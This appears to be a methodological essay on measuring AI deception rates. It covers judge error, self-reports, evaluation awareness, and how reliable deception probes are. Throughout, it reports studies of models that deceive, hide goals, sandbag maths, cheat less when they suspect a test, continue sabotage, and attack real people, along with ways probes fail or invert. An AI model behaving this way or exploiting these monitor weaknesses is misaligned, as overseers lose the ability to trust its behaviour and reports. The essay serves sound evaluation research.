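The judge adds another error. Kher and colleagues note that if the judge's verdicts vary at random, the estimated rate describes the whole pipeline, model and judge together. A consistent judge can still be consistently wrong. If it catches a share s of deceptive answers and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, it will report

observed rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

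If the observed rate is 1.5% and the judge catches only 80% of deceptions but never flags an honest answer, the true rate θ is 1.9%. If the judge still catches 80% of deceptions but also flags 1% of honest answers, θ is 0.6%. When deception is rare, false alarms distort the observed rate most, because nearly all the answers are honest.

Researchers often check the judge by hand. Taubenfeld and colleagues reviewed 100 of their judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. With a flat prior, that leaves a 5% chance that the judge errs more than 2.9% of the time. An error rate of 2.9% would hardly affect their study, where models often favoured one action in nine answers out of ten, but it is twice the deception rate in the example.

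### Self-reports and behaviour

A test also has to measure the right thing, and even highly repeatable results don't show that it does. Questionnaires are the best-studied case. They are much easier to run than tests that observe what a model does, so researchers have repeatedly checked whether models act as they describe themselves.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires on self-control and the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness, then set them tasks adapted from psychology. To measure sycophancy, for example, they had a model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether it changed its answer. About 24% of the links between trait scores and behaviour on the tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research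 on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

Perhaps traits devised for people don't describe how models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation with 300 questions about habits particular to language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras asked each of 25 models every question 30 times, then collected 2,500 of their answers to open-ended prompts. Three language models rated all of these answers, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

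The self-descriptions barely changed from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965. The two sets of raters agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. But the self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most consistently. Wordiness had the highest correlation, 0.40, though with 25 models even that could be chance. Models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words.

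The best linear prediction from a measure with correlation r leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. A questionnaire with a correlation of 0.09 therefore reduces the standard deviation of the evaluator's prediction error by 0.4%, and one with a correlation of 0.40 reduces it by about 8%. The ratings are noisy, so these figures probably understate what a self-report could add, but after correcting for that noise, the correlations for every trait except wordiness were still near zero.

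The ratings also showed a bias in the language-model judges. Their ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Contreras points out that comparing judges with one another cannot reveal a bias they all share, so an evaluator also needs some human ratings.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a gap between models' self-reports and their advice even though they had matched the two closely. They rewrote 155 questionnaire statements as advice a model might give, and built each dilemma so that one action followed a statement and the other went against it. They also told models to commit to one action, so the results don't apply to conversations in which a model would normally hedge.

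Self-reports do predict behaviour under some conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions in a specific task, such as whether they meant to flip cards carefully in a gambling game. When the task followed in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is about how well people's stated intentions predict what they do. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour under the same conditions. In a fourth task, on implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models gave more stereotyped answers when they had reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes.

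Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation between a model's sycophancy in one and its sycophancy in the other collapsed. The correlation held up better for honesty and implicit bias, which depended less on the immediate prompt. For sycophancy, the model seems to have been following its own earlier answers when they were in the same conversation. A deployed model won't usually have just filled in a questionnaire, so the result from separate conversations is the relevant one for an evaluator.

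The 0.40 is compatible with Contreras's 0.09 because Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model with itself under different settings, whereas Contreras compared models with one another. The average also covers wide variation between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without behavioural data on a particular model, an evaluator would not know whether its answers correlate positively or negatively with its behaviour.

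### When context changes the rate

The collapse for sycophancy suggests that there may be no single rate to estimate. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied how behaviour changes as a conversation gets longer in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering in character, for instance as a psychopathic personality, then asked whether it would say statements typical of that character. The first examples made little difference. With more examples, the model switched quickly to answering in character, after which adding more had little further effect.

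They explain this with Bayes' rule. The model behaves as if it were weighing two hypotheses, its usual persona and the new one, and each example is evidence for the new one:

log(odds of the new persona) = log(prior odds) + k × N^(1 − α)

Here N is the number of examples, k sets the strength of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. The researchers could also shift the whole curve by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. They fitted the formula at some vector strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones.

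The switch is sudden because equal increases in log odds produce unequal increases in probability. In natural logarithms, log odds of −6 correspond to a probability of 0.2%. Evidence that adds 3 units raises this to 5%, which a small test could easily miss. The next 3 units raise it to 50%, and 3 more to 95%. A benchmark of short prompts would sample only the start of this range, where the probability changes little.

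Suppose that 90% of a model's conversations are at the 0.2% end of this curve and 10% are at the 95% end. The average rate is 9.7%, which describes neither kind. It correctly forecasts the total number of bad answers, but it doesn't show that they are concentrated in long conversations, and it will be wrong as soon as the mix of conversations changes. It is better to estimate a rate for each kind of conversation and average the rates only when the shares are known.

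Bigelow and colleagues used small models and mostly yes-or-no questions, so a frontier model working as an agent might not switch as abruptly. Some evidence suggests that such a model's starting point matters. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found no unprompted sabotage of research in any model it tested. But in tests where a sabotage attempt was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

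### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness biases the estimate, and running more tests does not correct this. If a model deceives in 1.5% of test runs but in 7% of the same situations in real use, 20,000 test runs would still give an estimate of about 1.5%, with a standard error below 0.1 percentage points.

Two prominent figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 measure different things. The first comes from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each transcript from the audit. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings linked this awareness of being tested to something the model did. Mythos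 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

The second figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The gap between 43% and 96% has no meaning in itself, because the tests were different and considering a possibility is a much weaker criterion than acting on it.

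Neither figure gives the size of the bias. Suppose awareness of being tested shaped 43% of the 200 runs in the earlier example, or 86 runs. The rate of deception without that awareness could then be anywhere from zero to 44.5%. It would be zero if the model deceived in three runs only because it thought nothing was at stake. It would be 44.5% (89 of 200) if the model would have deceived in all 86 runs had it not suspected a test, in addition to the three in which it did deceive.

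cheema's main objection is that Anthropic reported how common evaluation awareness was in Mythos 5.2 but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An evaluator therefore can't tell how much to discount the alignment results. cheema also finds it unclear how common the awareness was, because the wording is confusing and the results are incomplete.

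In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR, an outside evaluator, was more worried and made evaluation awareness the main concern in its review of the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Researchers can only tell whether awareness of being tested affects a given model's behaviour by changing that awareness and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simple version of this experiment, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable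 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

So "modest" may have been a fair description of the earlier models but already be out of date. The result also shows how a test can exaggerate progress, since cheating fell by 46 points from one model to the next in the version with the added line and by 23 in the version without it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment, chosen because the effect seemed likely to be large there. The 34% baseline may also be too low if Fable 5.2 sometimes suspected it was being tested even without the line.

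Other experiments have steered a model's internals to change its awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when this awareness was removed and less common when it was added. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which describes a similar steering experiment on open-weight models, warns that a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences. The effect also differs between models, according to the companion summary, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, so an evaluator can't assume that a correction estimated on one model applies to another.

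A bad test result can still count against a model when awareness of being tested made it behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examine a cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

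### Setting the error

The evaluator can now build the error up from its sources. If the sources are unrelated, their variances add:

error variance = sampling + prompts + judge + difference between test and use

A bias that probably runs in one direction also needs a shift in the estimate. For example, suppose an experiment like peralice's suggests that awareness hides between 0 and 6 points of deception, with every value in that range equally likely. The evaluator should add the midpoint, 3 points, to the estimate and allow a standard deviation of 6/√12, or 1.7 points, for the remaining uncertainty. For the 3 deceptive answers in 200 runs, the full calculation might look like this, in percentage points:

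| Source of error | How to estimate it | Shift | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Posterior from the counts | 0 | 1.0 |
| Choice of prompts | Differences in rate between prompts | 0 | 2.1 |
| Judge | Hand-checked verdicts | 0 | 1.0 |
| Evaluation awareness | Runs with awareness raised or lowered | +3.0 | 1.7 |
| Total | | +3.0 | 3.0 |

The 2.1 is the error from the choice of prompts, which combines with the sampling error to give 2.3. The allowance for the judge reflects the uncertainty left after 100 correct verdicts. It doesn't shift the estimate, because missed deceptions and false alarms bias it in opposite directions. The estimate changes from 2.0% with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 5.0% with a standard deviation of 3.0, and the test's reliability falls to about a ninth of the value calculated from the counts alone. If the test were combined with an independent probe-based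 estimate whose standard deviation is 4, it would get a weight of 0.63 instead of 0.94.

These allowances are partly guesses, but leaving one out amounts to guessing that it is zero. More runs shrink only the first row of the table, so once the other rows dominate, the evaluator should spend the budget on new prompts, more hand-checking, or experiments on awareness. If the evaluator has no basis for even a rough allowance for behaviour in use, they can report a rate only for the tested situations under test conditions.

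## How far to trust a probe

A behavioural test gives a rate because it counts answers, but a probe gives only a score, and a score of 0.9 doesn't in itself mean a 90% chance of deception. To use that score as evidence, an evaluator has to know how often honest and deceptive responses each get scores close to 0.9.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Suppose an evaluator has set a threshold and tries it on 200 deceptive and 200 honest responses that played no part in training the probe or choosing the threshold. The probe flags 120 of the deceptive responses and 4 of the honest ones. Its hit rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 2%, so

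likelihood ratio of a flag = 0.60 / 0.02 = 30

likelihood ratio of no flag = 0.40 / 0.98 = 0.41

If the evaluator initially thought there was a 10% chance that a response was deceptive, a flag raises that to 77% and the absence of a flag lowers it to 4.3%. Raising the threshold usually makes a flag stronger evidence of deception and the absence of a flag weaker evidence of honesty. An evaluator who hopes to clear a model therefore needs a lower threshold than one who wants to avoid false accusations.

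The ratio of 30 depends on only four false alarms. With a flat prior, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, so the ratio could be from 12 to 75.

Applying a threshold loses information, and logistic regression offers a way to use the score itself. If half of the training examples were deceptive, the prior odds in training were 1, so the odds implied by the score are the likelihood ratio:

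likelihood ratio = score / (1 − score) = e^(w·h + b)

A probe score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9 (0.9/0.1). If a model deceives in 1% of its responses, a response with that score has about an 8% chance of being deceptive. This calculation holds only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that in a set where half the responses are deceptive, about 90% of those scoring 0.9 are deceptive. A probe that is calibrated on its training data can be badly miscalibrated on other data.

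To estimate θ, the evaluator can take the share of responses that the probe flags and correct it in the same way as for an imperfect judge. If the probe flags 8% of responses, the rates above give θ = (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or about 10%. But if the false-alarm rate on these responses is 5% instead of 2%, θ is about 5%.

A probe's likelihood ratio depends on which honest responses are used to measure its false-alarm rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Dividing their hit rates of 95–99% by their 1% false-alarm rate suggests a likelihood ratio of nearly 100. However, they measured the hit rates in settings such as concealed insider trading, and the false-alarm rate on chat unrelated to deception. The probe may well give an honest answer about a suspicious trade a higher deception score than an answer about cooking. If it flagged 10% of such honest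 answers, the ratio would be about 10.

### What AUROC leaves out

Two hypothetical probes show why AUROC cannot replace this calculation. The first gives half of all lies a very high score and scores the other half like honest answers, so its AUROC is 0.75. The second has an AUROC of 0.90. Its scores for honest answers follow a bell curve, and its scores for lies follow the same curve shifted upward. At a threshold that flags 2% of honest answers, the first probe catches 51% of lies and the second catches 40%, despite its higher AUROC.

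Even published hit and false-alarm rates may not be directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues count hits per run but false alarms per turn, so an evaluator can't divide their 19% by their 1% to get a likelihood ratio. Their runs average 16 turns. If false alarms occurred at random across turns, about 15% of honest runs would contain at least one, and a flagged run would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

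The AUROC of 0.979 helps a little here. It is the area under a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate, so the area above the curve is 0.021. If the strict threshold catches 19% of deceptive runs and flags a share f of honest ones, the area above the curve is at least 0.81 × f. That means f is at most 2.6%, provided the AUROC compares whole runs, as the sample sizes suggest. The likelihood ratio is then at least 7, and the false alarms must be concentrated in a few runs. Reporting both rates per run would have given the ratio directly.

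### Labels and beliefs

A probe's likelihood ratio measures how strongly its output supports whatever the labels record. Lies are hard to label because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, and nobody can directly check what a model believes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues, of the research group FAR.AI, deal with this by leaving intent aside. Their October 2026 study aims to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes are false, and it accepts three ways of establishing a belief:

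- **Contextual evidence.** The conversation clearly establishes the fact. For example, a tool reports that a payment failed, and the model tells the user that it succeeded.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The model reliably gives one answer when nothing pushes it towards another, then changes its answer under pressure.
- **Training-instilled belief.** The model does well on training data in a way that requires it to have absorbed the fact.

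A probe trained on these labels isn't meant to detect statements that are literally true but misleading, or omissions of something the user needed to know. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't concealing something.

The training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and exactly half end in a falsehood. Its labels rely on contextual evidence and well-known facts so that they hold for any competent model and other researchers can reuse them. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, but the researchers added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply may be honest or false regardless of whether the earlier answer was honest, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier lie. Much of the rest comes from games such as Werewolf and from prompts that press a model to lie. The researchers estimate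 that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using Claude Fable 5 as the standard.

Their most elaborate probe, axial, is a small neural network that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. They often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the score for one prefilled answer from the score for the opposite answer. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally then cancels out.

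The probes did well at detecting sabotage. In one scenario, an agent repaying a user's friends also had secret instructions to send $5,000 to a stranger. Across 14 such scenarios, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance improved with more training data and had not levelled off at the full training set.

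The researchers also tested lies that a reader could not detect from the transcript alone. On politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China often give false answers, all four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This figure probably overstates how well the probes work, because the researchers used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. That excluded 81–92% of each model's answers, presumably including most of the hard cases.

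### The same denial, true and false

The axial probe distinguished one model organism's false denials of a hidden goal from another's true denials of the same goal, with an AUROC of 0.995 and without access to the models' written reasoning. The goal was to steer business customers who ask about graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company.

Two separately trained models differ in more than whether they are lying, so the probe might have picked up some other difference between them. A second comparison makes this less likely because it uses a single model and changes only one line of its instructions. The Bird Labs organism pursues its goal only when that line says the customer is an enterprise. At a threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users.

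Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, an evaluator who tests the model as a free user could get a low score that is correct for that conversation but misleading about how the model treats businesses.

The Bird Labs organism was also the easiest of the eight tested. The table shows five of them. Its likelihood ratios assume a false-alarm rate of exactly 2%, but the actual rates were slightly lower.

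| What the organism does and denies | AUROC | Lies caught | Ratio of a flag | Ratio of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 47 | 0.06 |
| Steers advice towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 25 | 0.51 |
| Favours itself when comparing assistants | 0.90 | 17% | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Silently assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 24 | 0.53 |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 5% | 2.5 | 0.97 |

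The probe has a higher AUROC on the organism that favours itself than on the one that assumes its user is a woman, but it catches far fewer of the first organism's lies. Across all eight organisms, the median share of lies caught was 40%. At that rate, a 10% suspicion falls only to 6.4% when the probe raises no flag, whereas it fell to 0.7% with the figures for the same-denial test.

The organism that underperforms at maths may not have been lying in the relevant sense, because it may not have believed it had the goal. When the researchers put an example of its bad maths in the previous turn, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. That supports their explanation, but it also means the probe worked best once the conversation contained evidence of the behaviour.

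Asking the model worked about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and measured how much more probable "No" was than "Yes" as its next word. This *self-report* had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the axial probe's, and caught a median of 39% of lies. It requires access to the model's word probabilities but not a trained probe.

The test also left out some of the lies that matter most, those in which the model's written reasoning didn't show the hidden goal. Although the probe didn't see the model's reasoning, nobody knows whether it would do as well on a model that never puts its goal into words.

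The training data are largely artificial too. Most come from simple evaluations, only 5.5% of transcripts include reasoning, and one Google model and a modified version of it wrote 47% of the replies. A threshold set on such data may not work as intended on other data. One test used a hint that led models to abandon answers they had reliably given. Thresholds meant to flag 5% of honest answers flagged 0–7% with the axial probe on most models, but 20–97% with the two most elaborate probes on the two smallest models. When a probe flags 97% of honest answers, a flag is almost no evidence of dishonesty, because its likelihood ratio is at most 1.03.

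### Unfamiliar lies

Probes trained on less varied data transfer much less well. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on four open-weight models told to lie about simple facts. With the most data and the most access to the models' internals, the average AUROC was 0.99 on lies of that type and 0.67 on new types. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, more data kept raising the first figure but usually lowered the second slightly. More examples of a single type of lie may mostly teach a probe about that type. FIBS probably avoided this decline because each larger training set drew equally on 28 families of transcripts.

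An average over several unfamiliar datasets can also be misleading. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes had perfect AUROCs on familiar data, but the best reached only 0.722 on two unfamiliar datasets combined. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on one of those datasets, but none scored above 0.706 on the other, a set of role-plays. The easier dataset resembled the training data, in which the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the instructions differ. Model size may also matter, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on the role-plays with a 70-billion-parameter model.

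Some probes do worse than chance. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A standard probe on Llama-3.3-70B was *inverted*, meaning that it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than these lies (AUROC 0.12). A similar probe at the model's middle layer was good at ranking the lies above honest answers, but it caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. The second failure is easier to fix because it only requires a new threshold.

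Al Zami and colleagues also show how a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations. The researchers built several detectors from the difference in activations between honest and deceptive role-plays, but these mainly responded to the wording of a denial, whether or not it was true. When the lies and the honest denials used the same words, most of the detectors did no better than randomly chosen directions in the activations. Evaluators should therefore check a probe on honest and deceptive answers with identical wording.

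### The lie-detection contest

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, was more pessimistic about probes than FAR.AI. Its August 2026 account describes a month-long contest to detect lies told by three families of open-weight models. After the contest, the group's researchers ran five linear probes on 28 datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but each was also inverted on at least one unfamiliar dataset, giving lies lower scores than honest answers to a statistically significant degree. EleutherAI reports several cases in which the inversion was systematic, whereas a single inversion among so many datasets could have been luck.

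Its contest entry relied mostly on text. A small judge model answered the user's question itself, rewrote the suspect model's reply as a list of factual claims, and then decided whether the reply was deceptive. This method had a mean AUROC of 0.926 over six pairs of model family and dataset. Adding internal signals raised the mean to 0.945. The AUROC rose in five of the six pairs but fell from 0.923 to 0.905 for NVIDIA's Nemotron on the harder dataset.

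The probe accounts for only part of the gain. The team also showed each suspect model its own conversation, presented as if from an outside audit, and measured how strongly it favoured "no" over "yes" when asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The team used this self-evaluation on every example and gave it the same weight as the judge, but used its linear probe only when a conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check. Self-report also rivalled the probe in FAR.AI's test of hidden goals, so it seems a sensible baseline for any new probe.

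Adding internal signals lowered the AUROC for only one pair, Nemotron on the harder dataset, but raised that pair's balanced accuracy from 0.762 to 0.850. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest replies that the detector leaves unflagged. The signals made the ranking of replies slightly worse but the yes-or-no decisions considerably better. An evaluator who had only the AUROCs would have drawn the wrong conclusion about those decisions.

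### Different types of deception

Part of the trouble may be that models represent different types of deception differently. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's small Gemma 2 9B, using the instructions that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used to produce honest and deceptive training examples. It had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets and did worse than chance on one of them, at 0.374. Probes trained on each dataset separately reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was present in the model's activations.

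The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, along with more general variations. The best single probe improved the mean AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset improved it by 0.108, but they made that choice after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best of the 16 on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. So matching a probe to a type of deception seems to help, but an evaluator looking for an unknown hidden disposition may not know which type to choose.

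In one example, Natarajan and colleagues told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe based on instructions about overt lies did not. They suggest that the generic probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

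AgentDecept has too few examples of deception other than false claims to provide much evidence about those types. Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. At the loosest threshold, the false-claims probe caught all 37 of its deceptive runs. The three probes combined had those 37 and two more to find, but caught only 29 of the 39. The combination therefore missed at least eight runs that the false-claims probe caught by itself, presumably because the three probes had to share one limit on false alarms.

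Models also differ in how they deceive. Among the deceptions that the judge could classify, concealment accounted for 5 of 9 by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but only 1 of 66 by GLM 5.3 FlashX. The probe's hit rate on false claims would therefore be a better estimate of how often it catches deception by GLM than by DeepSeek. The probe also cannot detect a belief that the deceiving model kept out of the text, because it reads the activations of a second model as that model replays the transcript.

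### Using a probe in a new setting

A reliability measured on one distribution of responses is only a guess on another. The evaluator can include this doubt in the calculation. Take the invented probe with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and suppose the evaluator considers three possibilities for a new setting:

| In the new setting, the probe | Probability | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
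|---|---|---|---|
| works as before | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| cannot tell lies from honest answers | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| is inverted | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Average | | 39% | 6.2% |

The likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 30 to 6.3, and the ratio of no flag rises from 0.41 to 0.65. A flag now raises a 10% suspicion to 41% instead of 77%. The evaluator should average the rates before dividing, because an average of the three ratios would be about 18 and would mostly reflect the favourable case. The evaluator can estimate the probabilities by leaving one type of deception at a time out of the training data and recording how the probe does on it. Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to avoid detection without becoming more honest.

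An inverted probe biases the combined estimate at any positive weight. Suppose a model's true rate of deception is 40%, an unbiased test gives 40%, and an inverted probe gives 10%. Giving the probe a weight of 0.3 lowers the combined estimate to 31%, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to 37%. Only a weight of zero removes the error. A negative weight might help here, but it would make the estimate worse wherever the probe works normally.

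A large inversion is easy to spot if the evaluator can get labelled cases from the new setting, perhaps by using model organisms. With ten lies and ten honest answers, an uninformative probe would have an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a result near 0.12 would be a clear warning. But this sample would be too small to establish a false-alarm rate of 2%, because a probe that flagged none of the ten honest answers could still have a true rate above 20%.

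## What to do when the test and the probe disagree

An evaluator who has an estimate and an error for each cue can always take the weighted average, even if the test gives 20% and the probe gives 80%. Neither the average nor its calculated standard deviation shows this conflict. The standard deviation depends only on the two reliabilities, so it is the same whether the estimates are identical or 60 points apart.

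Landy and colleagues describe the same problem in vision. Suppose the slight difference between the two eyes' views indicates that a surface faces the viewer, while its texture indicates a slant of 60 degrees. If the cues are equally reliable, averaging them gives 30 degrees, which neither cue supports. People tend to merge cues that differ a little and to discount one when the cues differ a lot.

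### One source or two

In perception, signals that conflict strongly often come from different objects. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005), in *The combination of vision and touch depends on spatial proximity*, found that people using sight and touch together were close to optimally precise when both signals came from the same place and less precise when they came from different places.

*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) treats merging two signals as a question about whether they share a cause. In the experiment, a person sees a flash and hears a sound at the same moment, then reports where each came from. The model starts with a prior probability p that the flash and the sound share a source, then calculates how well a shared source and separate sources each explain the two sensed positions.

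If there is one source, both sensed positions are the same true position plus an error. The probability of getting that pair of readings, L₁, is an average over every position the source might have. It falls quickly as the readings move apart, because only large errors could then explain both. If there are two sources, each has its own position, and the probability of the pair, L₂, is the product of one probability for the flash and one for the sound. Bayes' rule, which *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot* writes out for this model, then gives the probability P of a single source:

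P = pL₁ / [pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂]

If there were certainly one source, the best estimate of the sound's position would be the usual reliability-weighted average of sight, hearing and prior expectation. If there were certainly two, it would leave out sight. The model mixes these estimates:

estimate = P × (estimate for one source) + (1 − P) × (estimate for two sources)

Körding and colleagues fitted the model to 19 people. On average, the errors had a standard deviation of 2.1° for sight and 9.2° for hearing, the prior was a bell curve centred straight ahead with a standard deviation of 12.3°, and p was 0.28. For a sound sensed straight ahead, those values give:

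| Flash sensed at | Probability of one source | Estimated position of the sound | Estimate if people always merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 36% | 1.6° | 4.6° |
| 10° | 27% | 2.5° | 9.2° |
| 20° | 7% | 1.3° | 18.4° |

With only these four parameters, the model explained 97% of the variance in people's responses. It fitted better than a model in which people never merge the flash and the sound (by 25 units of natural log likelihood) and far better than one in which they always do (by 311). The always-merge model was bound to fit badly here, because the flash and the sound came from the same place in only 5 of the 25 paired conditions.

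The model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment. When people judged that a flash and a sound had separate sources, they placed the sound too far from the flash. Körding and colleagues attribute this to selection, since people are most likely to infer two sources when an error has shifted the sound's sensed location away from the flash. An evaluator who sets aside conflicting cases selects for large errors in the same way. Suppose a test and a probe measure the same rate, their errors have standard deviations of 10 and 15 points, and their results differ by 40 points. On average, the test will be off by 12 points in one direction and the probe by 28 in the other, so using the test alone still leaves a sizeable error.

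### Checking the gap

The simplest check compares the gap between two estimates with the gap that their errors would typically produce:

gap in standard deviations = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose the test score is 20 (standard deviation 10) and the probe-based estimate is 35 (standard deviation 15). The gap divided by its standard deviation is 15/18, or 0.8. Errors alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time, so averaging is reasonable. If the probe-based estimate were 80 instead, the ratio would be 60/18, or 3.3, and errors alone would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 1,100 cases. The weighted average would be 38.5, which is nearly two standard deviations above the test score and almost three below the probe-based estimate.

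The check should use the full errors, because sampling error alone would make many tests and probes seem to conflict. Suppose a probe gives 12%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, for the model that gave 3 deceptive answers in 200 test runs. If we count only sampling error in the test, its estimate is 2%, which is 2.4 standard deviations from the probe's. After the allowances for prompts, judge and evaluation awareness, the test's estimate is 5% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the gap is an unremarkable 1.4 standard deviations.

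An evaluator can also follow Körding and colleagues and calculate the probability that both cues measure the same rate. Suppose this probability starts at 80%. Suppose too that if the cues measure different things, the true values differ by an amount with a standard deviation of 35 points. If the estimate falls back on the test alone in that case, the results for a test score of 20 are:

| | Probe gives 35 | Probe gives 80 |
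|---|---|---|
| Probability that both measure the same rate | 87% | 10% |
| Estimated rate of deception | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Standard deviation | 8.7 | 11.3 |

The conflicting probe hardly changes the estimate, but it makes the evaluator less certain, raising the standard deviation from 10 with the test alone to 11.3.

Falling back on the test is sometimes wrong. Landy and colleagues describe how people judge the slant of an ellipse partly by assuming that it is a tilted circle. If this gives a very different slant from comparing the two eyes' views, the shape probably isn't a circle, so the best estimate relies on the comparison. Similarly, a probe depends on new responses resembling its training data, and a behavioural test depends on the model acting in tests as it does in use. The evaluator should discount the method whose assumption is more likely to have failed, even if it is the less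 noisy one.

The check can also miss a conflict. If the judge and the probe each flag 20% of the transcripts but never flag the same one, their totals match even though they disagree on every flagged transcript. An evaluator can catch this by comparing *which* transcripts each one flags, much as *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* extends the causal model to use the timing of the signals as well as their number.

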